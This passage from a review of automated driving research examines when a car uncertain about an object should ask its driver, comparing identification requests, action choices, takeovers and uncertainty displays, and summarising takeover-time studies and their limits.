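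### Objects missed with confidence

Every measure so far starts from a detection. If the detector gives a wrong label a high score, or finds nothing, the car has no doubt to measure and does not ask a human. *TRIM* (2026) calls a failure to detect an object "silent" because the planning software receives no sign that the object is there.

These misses are common in single images. Taylor and colleagues ran a standard camera detector, YOLOv8x, with its cut-off lowered almost to zero, and it still missed 11 to 18 per cent of the labelled objects. A car has more chances to detect an object, since it captures most objects in many successive images and often with other sensors too.

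A form of conformal prediction can limit the misses by calibrating the cut-off itself. The software takes the highest cut-off for which

(n / (n + 1)) × R + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α

where R is the average share of objects missed across n calibration images and α is the permitted share. With 100 images and a limit of 20 per cent, R may be at most 19.2 per cent. Taylor and colleagues found that separate cut-offs for fog, rain, sand and snow all kept within this limit, while a single cut-off for all four missed 25 per cent of objects in fog. One set on clear days missed 28 to 36 per cent at night. Keeping to the limit required 1.6 to 6.2 false detections per image in bad weather and 43 to 117 at night. No system could ask a human about 43 boxes in one image, so the software has to settle most doubts about existence itself, for instance by waiting to see whether a box persists. (This work is a preprint,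 and its authors have yet to run the main evaluation of their own method.)

Some researchers instead train a second network to monitor the detector's internal activity for signs of failure. *LFA* (2026) trains one to flag any camera image in which the detector missed an object. *TRIM* does this for lidar and finds that a monitor using several successive frames recognises failures better than an otherwise matched one using a single frame. Such a flag applies to the whole scene and doesn't point to a particular object, so it could justify slowing down or a takeover request but not an identification request.

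The car has little time to ask a human. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped vehicle that it has already detected. The tracking software drops the vehicle after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more lead to a crash.

### When a human answer is worth having

Suppose the software has measured its doubt well. Asking still makes sense only if the answer is likely to be better than the software's own. Let L be the loss if the car acts on a wrong answer, and c the cost of asking, which includes the interruption and the delay. If the car acts on its own label, the expected loss is p(machine wrong) × L. If the human's answer replaces that label, it is p(human wrong) × L + c. Asking pays when

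p(machine wrong) × L > p(human wrong) × L + c

Dividing by L gives the limit for a request:

p(machine wrong) > p(human wrong) + c / L

If the human error rate is 12.5 per cent (the discussion of identification requests below gives the source), asking helps only when the machine's own risk of error is above 12.5 per cent plus c/L. This limit is 13.5 per cent if an error is 100 times as bad as a request, and 22.5 per cent if it is only ten times as bad. Below the limit, asking does harm. For example, if the machine misreads 2 per cent of 1,000 objects, replacing all its labels with human answers would increase the number of errors from 20 to 125.

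Both probabilities must refer to the same objects. A human error rate measured on a mix of easy and hard cases will be too low for the objects that trigger requests, because distance and darkness also make objects harder for people to identify.

The rule also treats all errors as equally serious, although mistaking a child for a bag may kill the child, while the reverse error causes a needless stop. A designer can account for this difference by having the car treat an object as dangerous unless the machine and the human both judge it harmless. The car then misses a dangerous object only if both are wrong. With a 5 per cent machine risk and a 12.5 per cent human risk, this happens 0.6 per cent of the time if their errors are independent. Asking can therefore improve safety even when the human is less accurate than the machine, though the car will make more needless stops. Independence is an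 optimistic assumption, because the same poor light may mislead both.

### Slowing down without asking

A car can also respond to doubt by braking gently, which requires nothing from a human. Let s be the harm from slowing down, including the delay and the risk of a rear-end collision. Slowing is better than asking when (risk remaining at the lower speed) × L + s is less than p(human wrong) × L + c.

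In an invented example, a request carries a loss of 1 unit, slowing a loss of 5 and an error a loss of 1,000. The machine has a 20 per cent risk of being wrong, and slowing reduces the risk of harm to 1 per cent. The expected loss is 200 for carrying on, 126 for asking and 15 for slowing. Asking would be the best choice only if slowing itself carried a large loss or removed little of the risk, as it might on a motorway with a lorry close behind.

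The two responses also work together, because slowing down gives the human more time to answer. Kuribayashi and colleagues designed a system that does both. It asks only about objects whose likelihood of being a risk is in an ambiguous middle range, and it treats them as dangerous until the human responds. The human can cancel a needless slowdown but does not have to find hazards the machine has missed. If nobody answers, the car slows down and loses some time.

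In their simulator, the car drove at up to 50 km/h and asked whether a pedestrian at the roadside meant to cross. It was due to start braking 50 metres from the pedestrian and asked 6 seconds before that, so at 50 km/h it had to ask from about 133 metres away. The Tempe car was travelling faster and first detected Herzberg at 107 metres, so a real car may not always detect its uncertainty early enough for this design. The simulator also supplied the pedestrians' positions and predicted intentions directly, without the errors of real sensors.

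A wrong answer is still dangerous, because the car cancels its slowdown when the human says a pedestrian will not cross. Kuribayashi and colleagues intend a short-range system to brake hard if the pedestrian does cross, but their experiment did not include one. They also left open how the software should weigh the human's answer against its own estimate. In the experiment, the human's answer always overrode the estimate.

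### How rare errors produce needless requests

Even an accurate trigger sends mostly needless requests if dangerous errors are rare. Suppose a car encounters 1,000 objects an hour and dangerously misreads one. If its trigger catches 95 per cent of such misreadings and also goes off for 1 per cent of other objects, the car sends, on average, 0.95 warranted requests and 9.99 needless ones an hour. That is about one request every five and a half minutes, and fewer than one in ten is warranted.

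| False triggers | Needless requests per hour | Share of requests that are warranted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 8.7% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 49% |

In the first row, the machine is wrong about only 8.7 per cent of the objects it asks about, which is below the 12.5 per cent limit. If all errors are equally serious, letting a human overrule the machine would therefore cause more errors than it corrects. Asking helps only if fewer than about 0.67 per cent of harmless objects set off the trigger.

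The comparison changes if needless stops do little harm. With a human error rate of 12.5 per cent, the requests would cut dangerous misreadings from 1 an hour to about 0.17, including those the trigger misses, but would cause 1.2 needless stops and 11 interruptions an hour. Slowing down at every trigger would cause 11 slowdowns an hour but interrupt nobody. Uber faced a similar choice when it delayed emergency braking because it feared false alarms.

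### How people respond to frequent false alarms

A needless request interrupts people and may make them respond less readily to the next one. *Compliance with Monitoring Requests, Biomechanical Readiness, and Take-Over Performance* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz's experiments on this "cry-wolf" effect. Three times in a row, he warned participants of an electric shock three minutes ahead and then cancelled it. During each warning, they could pay to weaken the shock by pressing a pedal. As the false warnings accumulated, fewer people pressed it, and those who did pressed later and less often.

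Zhang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a driving simulator. Twelve seconds before each of five pedestrian crossings, their system asked drivers to watch the road. Three of the crossings were empty. Every driver looked up each time, but their readiness to act depended on what they had met at earlier crossings. By the third request, only three of the six drivers who had met no pedestrians moved their hands towards the wheel. The camera had recorded the feet of four of these six, and none of the four moved a foot towards the brake. All the drivers who had already had to take over twice made both movements. These groups are too small to give reliable rates, but the direction of the difference matches Breznitz's result.

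Chen and Liu (2025), in *Impact of Road Event Recognition Reliability in Autonomous Vehicles on Driver Trust*, found almost no such effect. Sixty drivers aged 20 to 30 each made six simulated trips with 15 events, of which the system got one, three or six wrong. After a false takeover request, drivers responded to the next genuine one 0.14 seconds faster, a difference that could be due to chance. After a missed event, they responded 0.41 seconds more slowly. Misses also reduced trust more than false alarms did when the system made several errors.

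The results may differ because the consequences of ignoring a request differed. Breznitz's participants paid for each response, while Chen and Liu's drivers risked a collision if they did nothing. None of these experiments had anywhere near ten needless requests for each warranted one. Three of the five requests in Zhang and colleagues' simulator required no action. In *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2023), four of the eight takeover requests in the false-alarm condition were false. The sessions were also short, so they do not show how a driver would respond after months of requests every few minutes.

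Drivers also seem to respond more to an alarm when they can see the reason for it. Researchers distinguish false alarms, where there is no hazard, from unnecessary ones, where the hazard is real but resolves itself, such as a pedestrian who stays on the kerb. In *Unnecessary alarms*, Kass defines an unnecessary alarm as one that is correct according to the algorithm but followed by little or no response from the driver. According to Zhang and colleagues, Lees and Lee found that drivers braked more often and slowed down more with unnecessary collision warnings than with false ones, apparently because the warnings made sense to them. A request about a visible person at the roadside should therefore do less damage than one about an object that does not exist, provided the display marks the object. Raising the limit to reduce the number of requests carries a risk, however, because drivers in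 Chen and Liu's study reacted more slowly after the system had failed to warn them.

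## What the human can be asked: take the wheel, name the object or choose the action

An automated driving system that is uncertain about an object can ask the human for anything from a glance at the road to full manual driving. Researchers have designed and tested four main forms of request.

| Request | What the human has to do | What the machine goes on doing |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the road | Look up and get ready, without deciding anything yet | All of the driving |
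| Name the object | Recognise the object | Tracking, prediction, planning, steering and braking |
| Choose the action | Recognise the object and judge what the car should do about it | Steering and braking, often with a veto over unsafe choices |
| Take the wheel | Everything, including steering and braking | Nothing, once the handover is complete |

A smaller request is usually easier to answer, but it leaves more of the outcome to the software that was uncertain about the object. In the Tempe crash, answering "pedestrian" would have helped only if Uber's software had kept that label long enough to predict a path across the road, while "slow down" would have worked whatever label the software used.

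### Asking the driver to watch the road

A monitoring request is a prompt to look at the road while the car keeps driving. Zhang and colleagues link it to earlier systems that asked drivers to supervise when the automation's abilities became uncertain. In *Beyond mere take-over requests* (2019), Lu, Zhang and colleagues tested one on 41 drivers in a simulator. The system asked them to watch the road 12 seconds before a zebra crossing, then issued a takeover request 7 seconds later if pedestrians were crossing. On other drives, the same people received only a takeover request, 5 seconds before the potential collision. Drivers therefore had 5 seconds to take over in both versions, but the monitoring request gave them time to look at the road first.

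This request is suitable when the car detects a problem but cannot link it to a specific object. If the request is needless, the driver has only had to look at the road. Its weakness is the cry-wolf effect described earlier, in which drivers prepare less after needless requests. This matters because Zhang and colleagues also found that drivers who prepared more took over better.

A driver might mistake a monitoring request for a takeover request and take the wheel. To avoid this confusion, *Buzz Buzz* (2026), a study of vibrating cues for drivers who are busy with something else, recommends using only one kind of signal to keep drivers aware of the road. Takeover requests usually combine two or more, such as a sound and an image.

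### Naming the object: CooperationCaptcha

Even when a takeover succeeds, people steer less steadily after a spell of automated driving, and after driving in an automated convoy they follow the vehicle in front more closely. In *CooperationCaptcha*, Walch, Colley and Weber (2019) wanted to avoid the handover by having the driver label the uncertain object while the car kept driving. They took the name from CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from bots, for instance by asking which parts of a picture contain a car.

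Their 28 participants, mostly from a university and 25 years old on average, sat in a simulator and watched a film of a real drive through small towns and countryside. Meanwhile, they played a Tetris-like game on a phone. About 10 seconds before the car reached an object it could not classify, usually a traffic sign, the system beeped and showed a picture of the object on a screen in the centre console. The film also slowed down, to imitate a car that brakes to gain time. Each participant answered by touching the right label in a short list on one drive, and by pressing a microphone button and naming the object aloud on the other. Each drive had eight objects, of which three mattered for the driving.

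| | List | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to answer | 3.97 s | 5.43 s |
| Median usability score (out of 100) | 80 | 78.75 |
| Median workload score (out of 100) | 29 | 32.5 |

Pressing the microphone button alone took about 3.2 seconds. Only the difference in time was statistically significant. The averages make both methods look slightly better than they were, because they leave out requests that participants failed to answer within about 7 seconds, when the car had almost reached the object.

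With the list, participants labelled 87.5 per cent of the objects correctly. The remaining 12.5 per cent is the human error rate used in the earlier calculations of when a request is worthwhile. That rate comes from labelling traffic signs and similar objects in a simulator, where mistakes had no consequences, so it may not hold for a dark figure at the roadside.

Four seconds is quick for a person who was playing a game, but an emergency may not allow that much time. In Tempe, the label-change rule discussed earlier would have left about 3.8 seconds before the crash. At the average response time in this experiment, the answer would have come just after the car struck Elaine Herzberg, unless the car had slowed down while it waited. Identification requests are therefore better suited to objects that the car detects from far away and can approach slowly.

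When Walch and colleagues asked participants about their strategy, 25 of the 28 said they had hardly looked at the road or not at all. They looked at the picture on the screen and chose the label that matched it. This worked for signs with a fixed meaning but failed in three kinds of cases.

- **Objects that change.** A still picture captures a traffic light at one moment. It cannot show that the light is blinking, or that it has changed since the camera took the picture.
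- **Objects whose meaning depends on their place.** A close-up leaves out the surroundings, so a person who looks only at the screen may not know which road or lane a sign applies to.
- **Unusual or similar-looking signs.** Here a glance at the road might not have helped either. Only one of the 14 people who had to name a delineator (a roadside marker post) aloud gave a correct answer.

Another problem with spoken answers is that a correct one can still be useless to the car. On one of the drives, all 13 people who answered correctly about a traffic light said what it was, but only seven described it further. The car cannot determine from "traffic light" alone whether to stop. Another participant took almost 7 seconds to explain that a sign showed visitors what was in the town and did not matter for the drive.

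Walch and colleagues recommend replacing the still picture with live video, which would show a light changing. They also recommend separate buttons for "irrelevant" and "other", because the car can ignore an irrelevant object but may have to react to one that is missing from the list. But live video would not necessarily make people look up, and it might give them another reason to watch the screen.

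### ORIAS: naming the object against choosing the action

In *ORIAS*, Colley, Askari and colleagues (2021) developed the idea further and compared two versions of the question. The driver either names the object, for example "30 km/h sign", or chooses what the car should do, for example "slow down". Colley and colleagues explain the difference with a standard theory of situation awareness, which distinguishes perceiving the things in a scene, understanding them and projecting what will happen next. Naming an object mostly requires perception, while choosing an action also requires projection and should take more effort.

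Twenty people aged 21 to 29 drove both versions through a simulated German town, with eight unidentified signs each time.

| Mean result | Naming the object | Choosing the action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 8 | 6.75 | 4.5 |
| Correct, if "irrelevant" or "ignore" also counts | 7.30 | 6.80 |
| Time to answer | 5.86 s | 6.45 s |
| Mental workload (out of 20) | 7.25 | 10.35 |
| Usability (out of 100) | 82.5 | 72.9 |
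| Trust in the system | 4.36 | 3.75 |
| Feeling of power over the car | 2.41 | 3.04 |

All the differences except the one in time are statistically significant. The second row compares accuracy more fairly, since ignoring a sign is often a reasonable response to it. In that row, participants were right 91 per cent of the time when naming the object and 85 per cent when choosing the action, so most of the apparent advantage of naming disappears.

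Choosing an action was faster for one sign, a yellow one not meant for cars. Participants could see at once that the car should ignore it, but had trouble telling it from several similar signs. Choosing an action also lets people take account of the surroundings. When participants were asked afterwards what command they would have given the car, one said to ignore a sign warning of children because no children were in sight. But 51 of the 160 answers described the sign instead of giving a command, so some people evidently find it more natural to say what they see than what to do.

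When the car is uncertain about a person rather than a sign, Colley and colleagues favour asking the driver to choose the action. A label such as "pedestrian" does not indicate whether the person will cross, so the driver would also have to give a direction of movement or say that the person will stop.

The design also includes three precautions against a missing, hasty or wrong answer, the first of which deals with a missing one. Colley and colleagues assume that the car detects the problem 100 metres from the object while travelling at 50 km/h. It holds its speed for 4.4 seconds, so that a quick answer does not disturb the traffic, and then brakes gently at 2.5 m/s², stopping at the object 5.6 seconds later. It then asks the driver to take over. Naming an object took 5.86 seconds on average, by which time the car would already have slowed to about 37 km/h and would be 21 metres from the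 object. Some participants disliked the slowing, and one said that it built up pressure to decide. A sudden halt could also surprise the drivers behind, so Colley and colleagues want the car to stop at the kerb. In CooperationCaptcha, by contrast, the system eventually acted as if it had recognised the object and drove on, which a real car could not safely do.

As a second precaution, the driver has to press and hold the button for the chosen answer until the car has passed the object. Letting go cancels the choice. In earlier work on overtaking, people cancelled faster with this method than with a click, although they found clicking more usable. The driver can change a spoken answer only by speaking again before the car reaches the object.

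The third is a plausibility check. If the driver reports a 100 km/h limit in the middle of a town, the car should reject the answer, and it keeps its distance from other road users whatever the driver says. The check can catch only answers that conflict with data the car already has. If a driver dismisses a person in the dark as "irrelevant", the check would miss the mistake because nothing on the map contradicts the answer.

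The experiment did not test the hold-to-confirm button, because Colley and colleagues wanted to measure how quickly and accurately people gave a first answer. It also had no other traffic or pedestrians, and one of the first two options on the screen was always correct, which probably made the task easier than it would be on a road. Even without a game to distract them, participants still took almost two seconds longer to name an object than those who used the list in CooperationCaptcha. The two studies used different signs and screens, so the cause of the difference is unclear, but a designer should not rely on an answer within four seconds.

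### "Strong Together": when the driver starts the exchange

*Strong Together* (2020), a simulator study of 24 people, included a comparison with a takeover, which the two sign experiments lack. The driver could step in whenever the car seemed too hesitant, without the car having to ask. The study used two situations, one with a pedestrian who stood beside a crosswalk without meaning to cross and one where the car had to turn left through gaps in oncoming traffic.

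Participants used the car in four ways: they let it handle everything, took over with a lever on the steering column, pressed "Go" or "Stop" on a touchscreen, or responded in a dialogue where the car explained its difficulty and asked, for instance, whether the person really wanted to cross.

| | Car alone | Takeover | Go/Stop | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time at the crosswalk | 30 s wait | 14 s | 13 s | 24 s |
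| Whole drive | 185 s | 140 s | 139 s | 152 s |
| Overall workload | 17 | 42 | 39 | 35 |
| Mean rank (1 is best) | 3.13 | 2.08 | 2.04 | 2.25 |

Using the two buttons was as fast as taking over, and the car kept steering. The dialogue was slower, and several participants found it complicated or disliked the amount of text, although a few appreciated the explanation. All three ways of involving the driver demanded much more effort than letting the car drive, and the differences in workload between them were small. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that a smaller request feels much less demanding than a takeover, but it does show that a car can get a usable decision without giving up control.

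The car could veto a participant's choice throughout. If the chosen gap was too small for the turn, the car overrode the choice and waited. The veto works when the car can measure the danger itself, such as the distance between two vehicles, but it offers less protection when the car asks for help because it cannot assess the danger. Some participants noticed that their power was limited, and one complained that the buttons gave a deceptive impression of control.

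The test was easier for participants because the pedestrian never crossed. "Go" was therefore always the right answer at the crosswalk, and a participant who pressed it without looking did as well as one who had studied the pedestrian carefully.

### Showing the doubt without asking anything

A car can also display its uncertainty continuously and let the driver decide when to pay attention. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath showed simulator drivers a schematic uncertain face in unclear situations. *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (2013) reports that drivers who saw the face kept a longer time to collision when the automation failed and trusted the system more. In the same year, Helldin and colleagues used seven bars to show how sure the car was. Drivers who saw the bars looked away from the road for longer than those who didn't, but took over faster when necessary. They also trusted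 the automation less. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) highlights this difference in trust between the two studies.

Drivers' trust should match the car's reliability. In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2018) tested whether a display could achieve this. Their 34 participants rode along a simulated motorway at 70 mph for 20 minutes while searching for targets on a tablet. As fog thickened, one group saw an animated heartbeat rise from 50 to 140 beats per minute, while the other group had no such display. At the end, a stopped vehicle appeared ahead, and everyone received a takeover request 7 seconds before they would have hit it.

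Only the group with the heartbeat display lowered its trust as the fog thickened. These participants moved about 22 per cent of their viewing time from the tablet to the road in the last 40 seconds. After the request, their smallest time to collision averaged 2.8 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds in the other group. They also swerved less sharply, but did not react significantly faster. The display probably helped by making them aware of the traffic around them before the request came.

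With the display, participants spent 12 per cent of their time looking at it before the request, completed fewer of their own tasks even in clear weather, and reported more effort. The heartbeat also showed only how the fog affected the whole system, not where to look. It would have alerted a driver that the car was having difficulty, but would not have pointed out a woman with a bicycle.

Later designs try to keep the driver's eyes closer to the road. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024) compares three displays that show the car's uncertainty on the windscreen while the user is also doing another task. According to *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments*, showing the car's planned path increased trust in one experiment, but showing the predicted paths of other road users increased mental load.

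A display of the car's uncertainty requires no answer, so it cannot establish that anyone noticed. If the car must detect whether a human has started dealing with the problem, a display can support a request to the human but cannot replace it.

### What an acknowledgement proves

A button press shows that somebody in the car received the signal, but not that this person looked at the road, recognised the object or understood what would happen next. Designers can require a response that shows more, but it usually takes longer.

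| Response | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing a button | Somebody noticed the request | Whether they looked outside |
| Looking at the object | Their eyes pointed at it | Whether they recognised it |
| Describing it aloud | They can put a name to it | Whether they saw it on the road or on a screen |
| Choosing among options | Which option they preferred | Whether they were guessing |
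| Holding a button until the car has passed | They have not withdrawn the answer | Whether they are still watching |
| Steering or braking | They are physically able to act | Whether the action suits the scene |

CooperationCaptcha shows that people can label an object correctly without understanding the scene. Most participants picked the right label while barely looking at the road. A log of the experiment would contain prompt, accurate, time-stamped answers from people who could not have said whether, for example, a cyclist was next to the car.

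The picture on the screen that makes a question easier to answer also weakens the answer as evidence. Let q be the share of drivers who look at the road before answering, a their accuracy, and g the accuracy of those who do not look. The probability that a driver who answered correctly had looked is

P(looked | correct) = q × a / (q × a + (1 − q) × g)

Suppose half of all drivers look, and 95 per cent of those answer correctly. If the drivers who did not look have to guess among four options, their chance of answering correctly, g, is 25 per cent, and a correct answer raises the probability that a driver looked from 50 to 79 per cent. If a clear picture on the screen raises g to 85 per cent, a correct answer raises that probability only to 53 per cent. If the task is a plain button press that every driver can manage, the probability stays at 50 per cent.

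When a car cannot identify an object and asks a human, it has no correct answer to check the reply against. In air traffic control, a controller can catch mistakes when a pilot reads back an instruction because the controller knows the original. A car could use this method only by adding a question with a known answer, such as which side a detected cyclist is on. Some CAPTCHAs did this by pairing a word the computer could not read with one whose text was already known. Neither CooperationCaptcha nor ORIAS includes such a control question, and adding one would take seconds that the driver may need.

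Kunze and colleagues measured awareness with a stricter version of the same test. They froze the simulation without warning, blanked every screen and questioned participants about the traffic. The group that had seen the heartbeat display gave more correct answers. A car cannot pause traffic to question its driver this way, but researchers who want to know what a driver has understood look for more evidence than a button press.

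A gaze check takes less time because the driver does not have to say anything. *Saliency-Based Attention Shifting* (Shleibik, Sinclair and Haring, 2025) proposes one for hazards the car cannot label. A camera inside the car finds where the driver is looking. The system then projects a series of markers onto the windscreen to lead the driver's eyes from that point to the hazard, passing other things that matter for the decision, such as a vehicle in the next lane. The proposal is based on earlier work with a robot and a headset, in which each marker updated when the user's gaze landed on it. A car that worked the same way could record that the driver's eyes had reached the object.

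Shleibik and colleagues include the intermediate stops because people under pressure may fixate on the most conspicuous thing and miss an escape route. Their proposal is still a concept, with no prototype or user study, and it relies on another program to locate the hazard first. Gaze also doesn't prove attention, since a person can look straight at an object while thinking about something else. A designer could combine the two approaches by offering the answer options only after the driver's eyes had rested on the object itself.

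Too little time can also empty an answer of meaning. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, studied how drivers respond to a car's suggestions about routes, overtaking and avoiding collisions. They first had 315 people rate what each outcome was worth to them. They then valued each decision as

value = p × (gain if the suggestion is right) + (1 − p) × (gain if it is wrong)

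where p is the accuracy of the car. In two simulator experiments with 54 people each, drivers with more than 3.5 seconds came close to the decision with the highest value. Those with less time fell back on simple, cautious choices, such as always avoiding a collision whatever the car recommended. Caution may be the safest reflex, but an answer that would have been the same for a child or a plastic bag tells the car nothing about the object.

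An acknowledgement is therefore weakest as evidence in the emergencies where an investigator would most want to rely on it. Whether it can still shift legal responsibility is a separate question, as is how long a person needs to resume driving.

### Who first proposed it

The idea of requiring an explicit acknowledgement for an uncertain object has no clear single origin. Walch, Colley and Weber present on-the-fly labelling as their own suggestion in 2019, and Colley and colleagues credit them with it in 2021. Their suggestion drew on CAPTCHAs and on Walch's work with other colleagues in 2016 and 2017, in which the driver helps an automated car decide on its next action. *Strong Together* also describes a 2016 patent for a self-driving car that accepts the driver's input unless it breaks the car's rules. Research on displaying uncertainty is older still.

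These proposals treat the human's answer mainly as information for the car. Walch and colleagues write that the driver could "take responsibility" for classifying an object, but they propose keeping the answers to train better software and update maps, not as evidence of who made the decision.

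## Whether a human can respond in time

A human's answer helps only if it arrives while the car can still act on it. Most of the evidence on how quickly people respond comes from experiments on takeover requests. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject from 2010 to 2025, including six reviews. It compares how long drivers take to resume control with how long the car gives them (the "time budget") and with how well the takeover goes.

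They found no agreed figure for how long a takeover lasts. A 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and others, which they cite, covers 520 takeover cases and gives an average of 2.72 seconds, but the means of individual studies range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The means differ partly because researchers use the same term for different things. Some measure until the driver touches the wheel, and others until the driver first steers or brakes on purpose.

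### From noticing the request to driving steadily

The steps of a takeover can overlap. A driver may reach for the wheel while still working out what is wrong.

| Step | What researchers can observe | What they know about its length |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the request | Usually nothing | No separate average |
| Look up | Direction of gaze | No separate average, but drivers who are looking away respond later |
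| Put hands and feet on the controls | Sensors in the wheel and pedals | Varies little between situations |
| Understand the scene | Nothing directly | No separate average |
| Act | Wheel turned by more than 2 degrees, or brake pedal pressed by more than 10 per cent | 2.72 s after the request on average |
| Steady the car | Lane position and steering movements | Up to about 40 s |

The review has usable averages only for the first deliberate action, and the 2.72 seconds include all the steps before it. Liang and colleagues suggest that the time to reach the controls varies little because the movement is largely a reflex. If so, people probably spend the extra seconds they need in difficult situations on looking and understanding. A sensor that detects hands on the wheel can therefore register a response before the driver knows what to do.

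*DeepTake* (Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, 2021) cites studies with mean times of 0.87 seconds to brake, 19.8 seconds to respond to a request with a countdown, and 40 seconds to stabilise the vehicle. The countdown result is probably also the longest time in the meta-analysis, 19.79 seconds. A countdown tells drivers how long they may wait, so this time is a poor measure of how fast they could have responded. At 100 km/h, a car covers 76 metres in 2.72 seconds and more than a kilometre in 40 seconds.

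### What makes people slower

Liang and colleagues identify 23 factors that affect takeover time, some that make the task harder and others that limit the driver. The comparisons below come from simulator experiments by Körber, Li, Gold, Yoon and their colleagues, as reported in the review.

| Factor | Comparison | Mean takeover time |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Light or heavy, young drivers with no other task | 2.58 s or 3.52 s |
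| Other task | None or a phone conversation, young drivers in light traffic | 2.58 s or 2.76 s |
| Age | Young or old, no other task, light traffic | 2.58 s or 2.41 s |
| Age | Young or old, reading, little urgency | 3.61 s or 4.33 s |
| Urgency | 5 s or 7 s before the car reaches the hazard | 2.10 s or 2.89 s |
| Signal | Visual only, or visual and vibrating, while watching a video | 2.42 s or 1.88 s |

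Traffic had a much larger effect than the phone conversation, perhaps because a conversation leaves the eyes free while traffic adds things to check. However, the meta-analysis found that handheld devices slow people's responses. The two age results conflict, but the older drivers who were slower were also reading and under little pressure. Age may matter more when a driver has to put something down and look up.

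In the urgency row, drivers with two more seconds responded 0.79 seconds later, because people use some of the time they have. People may therefore be able to respond faster than they did on average in an experiment with a generous time budget. A fast average from an urgent experiment doesn't prove that the takeovers were safe.

Average takeover times also don't show how long the slowest drivers take. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when there was no urgency. Liang and colleagues report that takeover times typically have a long tail of slow responses. The young drivers who were reading had a mean of 3.61 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. If their times follow a lognormal distribution, which is common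 for such data, half of them respond within 3.2 seconds, but one in twenty needs more than 7 seconds and one in a hundred needs more than 9.6.

### How much time the car should give

Experimenters often give distracted drivers 7 seconds to take over. On the lognormal estimate, one in twenty drivers who were reading would not have steered or braked by then. Gold and colleagues tested 5 and 7 seconds at 120 km/h and found that drivers understood the situation poorly even with 7. In the studies that Liang and colleagues tabulate, the recommended time budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds.

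Liang and colleagues propose replacing the fixed figure with a sum:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer is the time left after the driver's first input for actions such as choosing and completing a manoeuvre. Subtracting the typical takeover time from the recommended budget in each study gives an average buffer of 6.00 seconds, compared with an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds, so most of a sufficient budget is for driving after the first reaction.

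The 6-second average may be too low. In eight of the eleven studies it is based on, the recommended buffer is at least as long as the longest one tested, so a longer one might have worked better. But one study recommends 15 seconds at 60 km/h, and without it the average falls to 5.3 seconds. Li and colleagues directly compared buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds and found that 4 seconds was the shortest that met their preset collision rate.

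Liang and colleagues expect results to improve as drivers get more time to respond, then level off and eventually decline, because drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm. They have not measured this. The best amount of time may also differ between people, since older participants in one study preferred 45 seconds to 15.

An adaptive budget requires the car to predict how long its driver will need. Pakdamanian and colleagues trained a neural network on the 10 seconds before each request in a simulator, using eye movements, heart rate, skin conductance, vehicle data and a questionnaire. It was 96 per cent accurate in predicting whether the driver would respond, 93 per cent in predicting which of three bands the takeover time would fall into, and 83 per cent in predicting which of three grades the driving would deserve. They suggest that after a poor prediction, a car could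 warn the driver to engage less with another task. Liang and colleagues regard steering-wheel and pedal sensors as better proven for this purpose than wearable devices, which are prone to noise.

Predictions about the driver solve only part of the problem when the car is uncertain about an object. A car can ask early about a motorway exit because the map shows where it is, but it can ask about an unknown object only after detecting it. The time budget is therefore the detection distance divided by the speed. At 100 km/h, a budget of 7 seconds requires the car to detect the object 194 metres away. If the car detects it at 100 metres, it can gain time only by slowing down, whatever it predicts about the driver.

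### Taking control and driving safely

Drivers who respond quickly do not necessarily respond well. Pakdamanian and colleagues cite a study by Louw and others in which takeover time and takeover quality appeared to be independent. Researchers also disagree about what makes a takeover good. Gold and colleagues treated a long minimum time to collision (the gap to an obstacle divided by the closing speed) as a sign of quality, but Radlmayr and colleagues objected that drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly, which is uncomfortable.

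Wang and Zhou gathered 20-second recordings of 16,446 takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers of Level 2 cars. They excluded cases such as those in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, leaving 6,206. In 65.6 per cent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began doing so before the assistance switched off, so the driver and the system were briefly both acting on the car.

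In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on a vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, the lowest time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. Where the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

This shows that danger can keep growing for about a second after a human takes control, while braking builds up. It does not show that the humans made matters worse, because the gap was already closing, and many drivers probably intervened for that reason. These drivers were also supposed to be supervising, and many chose when to take over, so they were better prepared to respond than someone who has to look up from a film.

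### What simulators leave out

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a typical experiment. Participants at Delft University of Technology did a memory task while sitting in a simulated car travelling at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway. Between 30 and 60 seconds after the automated driving began, the car issued a takeover request, 7 seconds before it would reach a collision ahead. They had instructions to drop the memory task as soon as the car issued the request.

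Controlled simulator experiments let researchers compare one driver with another, but every participant knows that a request is coming soon and that they can't be injured. A Level 3 user might go an hour, or months, without a request. The hazard in the experiments is also usually obvious once the driver looks up, whereas an uncertain object on the road may be a dark shape that a person also needs time to recognise.

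Times from real cars look shorter. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that Favarò and colleagues collected from four manufacturers, less than half the meta-analysis's 2.72 seconds. But the manufacturers' drivers were probably trained test drivers who were watching the road, so the two averages differ in the people as well as the setting, and the gap doesn't show that simulators exaggerate the time people need. Wang and Zhou's recordings show real danger, but the drivers' job was to supervise. None of these figures measures how long a Level 3 user on a real road would take to look up and recognise an uncertain object.

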